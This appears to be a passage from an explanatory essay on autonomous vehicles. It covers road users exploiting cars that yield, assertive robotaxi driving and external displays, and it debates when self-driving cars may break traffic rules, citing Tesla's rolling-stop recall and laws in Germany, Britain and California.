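People can learn this lesson only if they can tell which cars are autonomous, and seven of the interviewees said that wasn't always clear. The car's behaviour must also depend on something other people can see, such as a stop sign. When a car halts because of a small change in the software's estimate of risk, the driver behind can't see the cause, and so can't learn from experience to expect it.

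Another measure, Bayesian surprise, is how much a new observation changes a prediction. If brake lights reduce a driver's confidence that the car ahead will keep going from 95% to 20%, the usual formula gives a surprise of 2.8 bits, even before the car has stopped. The measure's weakness is that it also rises when an observation confirms what the driver expected. If confidence that the car will keep going rises from 70% to 95%, Bayesian surprise is about 0.3 bits. Engström and his colleagues therefore proposed a measure called Antithesis, which counts only evidence for an outcome that had seemed unlikely and would be zero in the second case. In their examples, it stayed at zero more often than Bayesian surprise.

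They tested the measures on recordings that Waymo cars made of other vehicles nearby. This showed that surprise can be calculated from real traffic, but it didn't compare Waymo's driving with anyone else's. The same method could score an autonomous vehicle's own movements. The result would depend on whether the model predicts what an ordinary person in the next car would predict, which is harder to check than whether its predictions are correct. Such a score would still be better evidence in the dispute than rear-end crashes are.

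### People who take advantage

Some people take advantage of a car once they learn that it will yield. Ten of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described cutting the cars off, slowing them down or stepping out in front of them, or seeing others do so. One driver merges in front of "a robot car" because it is sure to give way. A cyclist gradually slowed down in front of Cruise cars, which would not pass, until the cars stopped completely.

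More participants reported the opposite. Nineteen said they were more cautious around the cars, and seventeen said they let the cars go first. This caution may wear off. SWOV cites research in which cyclists who had already met a self-driving shuttle felt more positive about it but were less willing to give way to it.

Most people wait on the kerb because a human driver might not have noticed them. A car that almost always notices pedestrians, and always stops for them, removes that reason to wait. If ten people per kilometre stepped out and each delayed the car by 8 seconds, a 5-kilometre trip would take nearly seven minutes longer (these figures are again invented). Pedestrians who trust the car to stop may also endanger themselves by stepping out when it is already too close, or by mistaking an ordinary car for an autonomous one.

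Some of this behaviour is hardly exploitation. On streets where drivers ignore people waiting at a crosswalk, a pedestrian who steps out in front of an autonomous vehicle may only be taking the priority the law already gives her. A company that trains its cars to resist such people could end up restoring the custom of ignoring them. The same can't be said of the bluffing cyclist or of people who attack the cars. Andriola and colleagues found many accounts of road users trying to damage or disable the vehicles.

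### Driving more assertively

Developers have also been adapting. By about 2017, according to Transport Topics, Waymo was using simulation to teach its cars to inch forward at flashing yellow lights, and Cruise's chief executive wrote that its cars had to be assertive and "sometimes a bit creative".

Crash patterns up to 2023 may reflect such changes. Andriola and colleagues found that the share of autonomous-vehicle crashes in left and right turns had declined in recent years, while the share involving objects on the road or narrow streets had grown. They suggest that less hesitant driving might explain both. If so, other kinds of collision replaced some rear-end crashes. But these figures are again shares of a few hundred crashes, and the growth on narrow streets could just mean that the companies had started driving on more of them. Rear-end crashes involving cars that had stopped or were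 slowing down made up roughly the same share throughout.

Waymo has moved further towards assertive driving since 2025. Around the start of that year, a San Francisco pedestrian had already complained, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, that its cars often failed to stop for him. He said some friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, while others found them too aggressive around schools. Waymo answered that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward motion, and consider how fast and how close other vehicles are.

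That policy makes sense for someone standing at a crosswalk reading a message, but it works badly for a careful pedestrian who waits to see whether the car will stop. Because she doesn't step forward, the car keeps going, and she concludes that these cars don't stop. A bolder person steps off the kerb, and the car yields. Assertive driving may therefore reduce exploitation while rewarding the people most willing to take risks.

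Evidence about the overall effect is thin. The peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles, only a third of the 170.7 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by December 2025, so most or all of its data must come from before the change. Later totals mix both styles of driving. Waymo's school-bus and freeway violations came after the change, but in its filings the company attributes them to wrong priorities and poor recognition and does not cite assertiveness as a cause. A useful test, which Waymo has the data to run, would compare hard braking, honking and crashes on the same streets before and after a software release.

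Driving more like the locals should make a car stand out less. But some of what locals do is illegal, so developers have to decide how much of it to copy.

### Lights, screens and sounds

A car could also signal what it is about to do. Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested light signals on a car whose driver was disguised as an empty seat. Such signals are usually called external human-machine interfaces, and a few carmakers now sell models with them.

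The interviewees mostly liked the idea of extra signals. Thirty-seven favoured screens with symbols or text, 18 favoured lights, and 32 wanted the car to show its intentions, such as turning or stopping. Sixteen thought extra signals were unnecessary, some because the cars already drove so carefully.

Experiments have given mixed results. In some that Nordhoff and colleagues review, pedestrians crossed earlier when the car had a display because they trusted it more, while in others the display made no difference. They also note that most earlier research tested one pedestrian with one car in a simulator or virtual reality. On a real street, several people may see the same message, and each may think it is meant for them. Crossing earlier is an improvement only if crossing is safe, and "go ahead" on one car's screen doesn't mean the driver in the next lane will stop. A message about what the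 car itself will do, such as "stopping", avoids implying anything about other drivers.

In Stockholm University's *He wants to help self-driving vehicles and road users understand each other*, Brown doubts that new lights and sounds will help much, since people may struggle to keep track of them. But people already know how to read a car's movements. When a car brakes early and gently for a pedestrian, both she and the driver behind can see what it is doing without a screen. If the car's movements contradict its display, as they would have when the car beside the waiting family began to move, people will sensibly believe the movements.

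Displays seem more useful when a car isn't moving and nobody can see why. Drivers behind a robotaxi that is waiting for remote assistance don't know whether it will leave in two seconds or twenty minutes. A "waiting for help" sign in the rear window would at least let them decide to go around.

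## When a car may break a traffic rule, and who decides

Going around a stopped robotaxi may mean crossing a solid line. A human driver checks that the road is clear and crosses, and a police officer who saw this would probably ignore it. An autonomous vehicle waiting behind the robotaxi can cross only if someone has decided beforehand that its software should allow it.

No exception to the rule applies here, so the car would be breaking it. Whether a car should ever break a traffic rule depends a good deal on the reason.

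| Reason for breaking the rule | Example | What happens if the car obeys |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid a crash | Swerving across a solid line to miss a fallen scooter rider | Someone may be badly hurt |
| To get past an obstruction | Crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van | The car and everyone behind it wait, possibly for hours |
| To match human habit | Driving at 35 in a 30 zone, or rolling through a stop sign | The car loses a little time and may surprise the driver behind |

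The need to swerve around a fallen rider can justify breaking a traffic rule, but it doesn't justify speeding every day. Safety reasons can be hard to separate from habit, though. A car that keeps up with fast motorway traffic is copying other drivers' habit, but its developer may argue that driving much more slowly than everyone else would cause crashes.

### Breaking a rule for safety

The expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 also recommended considering when automated vehicles might be allowed to break traffic rules. Reed and colleagues, three of whom served in that group, argue that strict compliance won't always be safest. Their main examples are speeding and driving onto the pavement. British law makes it an offence to drive on a footpath, but drivers have a defence if they can prove they did it to save a life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. A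 car programmed never to leave the road might hit someone a human driver would have avoided.

To use the same discretion, a car would have to estimate the risk of obeying the rule and the risk of breaking it, and break it only if that was safer. Risk-sharing planners already make this kind of calculation, and it too leaves out any pedestrian the sensors have missed.

Reed and colleagues looked for agreement among responses to a consultation that Britain's law commissions opened in 2018. The 178 respondents included carmakers, police forces, charities, law firms and private individuals. Most of those who addressed the question thought a car should be allowed to mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through, but only about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority thought a car should never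 do it. The respondents chose to take part, and some had a commercial interest, so these shares don't measure public opinion. Still, support fell as the reason changed from preventing a crash to saving time.

No respondents wanted cars to go much faster than the limit, but some would allow a small excess for 5 or 10 seconds, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives. Suppose a car has to gain 50 metres on a truck travelling at 60 km/h. This takes 9 seconds if the car stays at the limit of 80 km/h. Speeding up to 90 km/h cuts that to 6 seconds, so the car leaves the oncoming lane 3 seconds sooner.

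Opponents replied that a car should not start a manoeuvre that might require speeding, and should abandon one that turns out to require it. This is a good rule for planning, but it helps less when the car is already beside the truck and an oncoming vehicle comes round a bend.

Another suggestion was to let cars briefly exceed the speed limit where it drops, so that they don't have to brake sharply. This seems unnecessary for a car with a detailed map. A car slowing gently from 50 to 30 miles per hour, at 1.5 metres per second squared, has to start braking about 107 metres before the sign, and it can get the sign's location from the map long before that.

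### The case for strict compliance

Some respondents warned that any tolerance would become the real speed limit. British police guidelines generally recommend action only from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Human drivers use this margin unevenly, and many don't know it exists. A planner designed to save time and allowed to use the margin would drive at 34 mph on every clear 30 mph road, and so would every other car with the same software. A car has 28% more kinetic energy at 34 mph than at 30.

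Obeying speed limits also saves lives. *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, a review of Britain's road rules by Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021), cites a finding that speed cameras reduced crashes causing death or serious injury by over a third, and an estimate that technology preventing almost all speeding could halve fatal crashes. Both figures are for human drivers. The benefit could be smaller for autonomous vehicles, which may react faster, but being hit at a given speed would injure a pedestrian just as badly.

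Strict rules can also treat people more equally. Tennant and colleagues mention studies in which drivers were less likely to yield to pedestrians from some racial groups, and others in which drivers of expensive cars yielded less often. A car that learns from human drivers when to yield could learn these biases too. A fixed duty to yield gives everyone at the crosswalk the same priority, as long as the sensors detect everyone equally well.

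Speeding would also be harder to prosecute if cars could speed whenever their software judged it safer. In Britain, a prosecutor needs to show only how fast the car was going, not what the driver intended. With this exception, the prosecutor would have to challenge the software's judgment, using data and code that the company controls.

Human drivers escape punishment for most small violations because nobody sees them, and nobody has had to decide whether leaving these violations unpunished was good policy. But an autonomous vehicle records its speed throughout the trip, so strict enforcement could uncover an enormous number of tiny offences. Reed and colleagues ask whether the authorities should prosecute all of them.

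Strict compliance is hardest to defend when obeying a traffic rule would cause a crash. Its supporters can answer that software allowed to leave the road will sometimes do so by mistake, perhaps to avoid a plastic bag. That risk justifies a high threshold for leaving the road, but hardly a ban on it.

### Turning soft rules into hard ones

Tennant and colleagues worry more about what happens to the rules themselves. They describe driving as governed by physics, law, official advice and habit. Britain's Highway Code, for example, tells drivers what they "must" do and what they "should" do. Only breaking a "must" rule is itself an offence, but a court may take a breach of a "should" rule into account.

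An engineer has to decide how to encode the word "should" in the Highway Code. Making it a hard limit treats advice as law, while attaching a penalty to ignoring it requires a number that the Code doesn't contain. Tennant and colleagues fear that encoding the rules will erase these differences, harden rules that people apply flexibly, and make driving the same in places with different customs.

The Highway Code, for example, says drivers should flash their headlights only to show that they are there, but British drivers often do it to let someone else go first. A car that interpreted a flash according to the Code would not recognise the offer, and both vehicles might wait. Tennant and colleagues compare this problem to a "work-to-rule" protest, in which employees follow their contracts to the letter and show how much the work normally depends on improvisation. In an earlier survey of 8,971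 people in 15 countries, 88% agreed that the road has unwritten rules.

The argument is persuasive about signals and courtesies, but flexible rules have often favoured drivers. Tennant and colleagues describe how motoring organisations in Britain and the United States lobbied for rules that suited cars, while pedestrians gave up the road because it was dangerous to insist on using it. Preserving today's customs would keep that advantage for drivers. A hard rule could give pedestrians back some priority, or it could build their disadvantage into the software. Tennant and colleagues therefore want a democratic debate about which rules to encode. Their study is historical and conceptual, so it doesn't measure how far the rules have already hardened.

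### Passing a cyclist

A common reason to cross a solid line is to give a cyclist room. Suryana and colleagues invited 35 experts on automated vehicles and put this case to the 18 who took part. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, nearly all in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain.

The experts watched a short video of an automated car coming up behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The cyclist was travelling at half the car's speed, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had to get to an important meeting. The interviewer asked what the experts thought the road users would do next, and why.

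Some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. Only one, the sole participant with a background in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said it should stay behind the cyclist. The paper cites six who thought it should overtake. They argued that following the cyclist would hold up traffic, increase emissions, frustrate the passenger and make the cyclist nervous. One expert expected the car to stay back to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another thought a slow queue would be more dangerous.

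Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first and that obeying the law should be the default, with limited departures where the law conflicts with more important values. The interviews only weakly support that conclusion. The researchers asked for a prediction, so the experts who gave a moral judgment were those who chose to offer one. One of the six who favoured overtaking is also cited later in the paper as an advocate of strict rule-following. The researchers later asked the experts to rank staying behind, squeezing past within the lane and using the opposite lane, but left those answers for future work.

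Several experts who predicted overtaking also assumed that a human would take the wheel to do it. A driverless taxi doesn't have that option.

The disagreement partly reflects what different laws allow. One expert pointed out that British drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour. The Highway Code lets them cross a solid white centre line to do so if the road is clear. Some American states also let drivers cross a double yellow line to pass a bicycle safely. Where the law has such an exception, the car can pass the cyclist without breaking a rule.

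Without one, the car would have to confirm that enough of the road ahead was clear. At 30 miles per hour, it takes about 6 seconds to gain 40 metres on a cyclist doing 15, and the car travels 80 metres in that time. An oncoming car at the same speed covers another 80, so the car's sensors must cover at least 160 metres of empty road. Road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers can't see far enough to overtake. Staying behind the cyclist for a mile adds only two minutes to the trip.

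### What people in Bristol expected

Most people outside the industry have had little say in this. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) reports on eight focus groups with 65 people in the Bristol area and on online debates that drew 195 usable comments from 104 people. The groups met in 2018, soon after two fatal crashes involving automated driving in the United States. Participants were better educated than the British population and more likely to be middle-aged and white. The online contributors were mostly men, and many were over 60.

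People generally expected the cars to follow the Highway Code and often saw this as their main attraction. Cyclists especially looked forward to cars that would leave them the recommended space, keep to the speed limit and never get angry. One participant thought a passenger looking at a phone might not mind waiting behind a bicycle for a while. The experts in the cyclist study gave more weight to passengers' impatience.

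But the same groups doubted that a perfectly law-abiding car could get through traffic. They talked about edging out of a side road, where a cautious car might wait "for two days". One group discussed students who stand at a crossing looking at their phones and glance up to let cars go past. Someone called this "consensual breaking of the rules" and wondered how it would work with no driver to look at.

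Participants seemed to want cars to follow the law strictly where a violation endangers someone, as with speeding or passing a cyclist too closely, but to have flexibility where everyone involved has agreed to it. Ricci and colleagues don't report how many people held each view, so this is only a pattern in the discussions. Some participants also wanted standard national rules, and one did not trust car companies to decide whom a car should protect in a crash.

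### A rolling stop in software

Tesla is the clearest example of a company programming its cars to break a traffic rule because human drivers often do. While its Full Self-Driving software was in public testing, a feature let the car roll through some stop signs, depending on the driving style the owner had selected.

According to Tesla's January 2022 recall report, the car could go through a stop sign without stopping only at all-way stops, at up to 5.6 miles per hour, where every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The software also had to have a good enough view and detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition wasn't met, the car was supposed to stop.

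These conditions were probably stricter than those most human drivers apply. At 5.6 miles per hour, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes moderately can stop in about 2 metres. Tesla reported no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, and Elon Musk said there had been no safety issue.

But the conditions depended on the software detecting everyone nearby. A full stop gives the car more time to detect someone it has missed. That person can't tell whether the software has detected her, but she can see the car stop. The human driver still had to supervise the car, but might not have expected it to roll through the sign.

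After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to disable the rolling-stop feature in 53,822 cars. The agency held that entering an intersection without stopping could increase the risk of a crash. The recall was negotiated, so no court considered whether a rolling stop could ever be acceptable. American states write the traffic laws, while NHTSA, a federal agency, deals with vehicle defects. In practice, NHTSA treated a deliberate breach of state traffic law as a defect in the car.

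After removing the feature, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023, partly because the software could still enter intersections with stop signs without stopping completely.

### Double parking in San Francisco

Tesla and NHTSA both knew the cars were breaking the stop-sign rule. In 2021, Cruise and San Francisco disagreed about whether there was any violation.

The dispute was over double parking, which means stopping in the traffic lane beside parked cars, in this case to let passengers in or out. California's vehicle code generally prohibits it, but taxi and delivery drivers in San Francisco do it constantly. If the city was right, a robotaxi that double-parked was copying their illegal habit. But if Cruise was right, the stop was legal, and a permit condition requiring the car to obey traffic law wouldn't have prevented it.

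A cyclist who has to swerve around the stopped car is in the same danger whether or not the stop is legal. It would therefore have been more useful to settle practical questions, such as how far a passenger should have to walk to an empty kerb and which streets are too busy for a car to stop in the lane.

San Francisco had a limited say in this because state agencies issue robotaxi permits in California. In June 2022, the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in the city.

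### Who should write the limits

Reed and colleagues think legislators should decide, by approving an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores how good or bad a car's behaviour is, based mainly on safety. Governments would develop it with the public, test it in simulation and revise it as evidence came in. Different countries could choose different values, and carmakers would still compete on comfort and style. Passengers couldn't change the formula. Reed and colleagues reject an earlier proposal for an "ethical knob" that would let the occupant choose between protecting himself and protecting others.

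Reed and colleagues are right that a company shouldn't settle these questions privately, but they don't provide a working formula. Any such formula would need the same contested weights as the planners that share out risk. It could also let a car break any traffic rule whenever doing so scored slightly better. If cars ran red lights on that basis, other road users could no longer rely on the lights. Reed and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that unpredictable driving might itself be unlawful.

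The public may find particular permissions easier to debate than numerical weights. Most people can form an opinion on whether a car may mount the kerb at walking pace to let an ambulance pass, but few could say what weight a formula should give to driving on the pavement. Simulations would help, as Reed and colleagues suggest, because people could see how a car would drive under a proposed setting.

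### What the law now says

International rules mostly leave the matter to each country. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system, when active, to comply with the traffic rules of the country where the car is driving. Austria and Nevada also require automated vehicles to obey their road rules. A model law that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for American states in 2019 is looser. It calls for evidence that a vehicle is "capable of complying with traffic laws" and recommends interpreting those laws to accommodate automated vehicles.

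Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, an obstructed car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first put itself into a safe state, normally by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a remote human "technical supervisor" and sends the data the supervisor needs to judge it. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre, but the car must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

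This procedure works well for the broken-down van. The car waits while a person looks at the scene, then crosses the line. The final check also offers some protection against a mistaken answer like the one that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. But the procedure is too slow for avoiding a crash, and it doesn't permit the car to copy human habits. A car behind a cyclist wouldn't normally qualify either, because it can continue lawfully at the cyclist's speed.

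Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for driving as a whole. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally". The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it doesn't require perfect compliance. The company behind the vehicle is responsible for how it drives, and regulators can order changes or impose fines.

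The government has yet to decide how low a risk counts as "acceptably low". The Act requires it to publish a statement of safety principles, meant to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government asked for evidence on those principles in June 2025 and said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. A standard based on overall risk could allow an occasional unlawful swerve, but it probably couldn't allow a car programmed to speed on every trip, because that car's risk of committing an infraction would be very high.

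Singapore's technical reference, TR 68, addresses the problem earlier, in the wording of the rules. More exact wording can prevent arguments like the one over double parking, but it can still produce a bad result in a situation the drafters didn't foresee. TR 68 is also a provisional standard.

California has focused on what happens after a violation. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Under a state law that took effect on July 1, 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The notice carries no automatic fine, but it goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

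Officers and the department still have to decide when a violation is justified. An officer who sees a car cross a solid line to get around a fallen cyclist can decide not to issue a notice, as he might with a human driver. If he issues one, the department has to judge the company's explanation. Developers could gradually learn from its decisions which violations the state will accept, but only if the department publishes its reasons.
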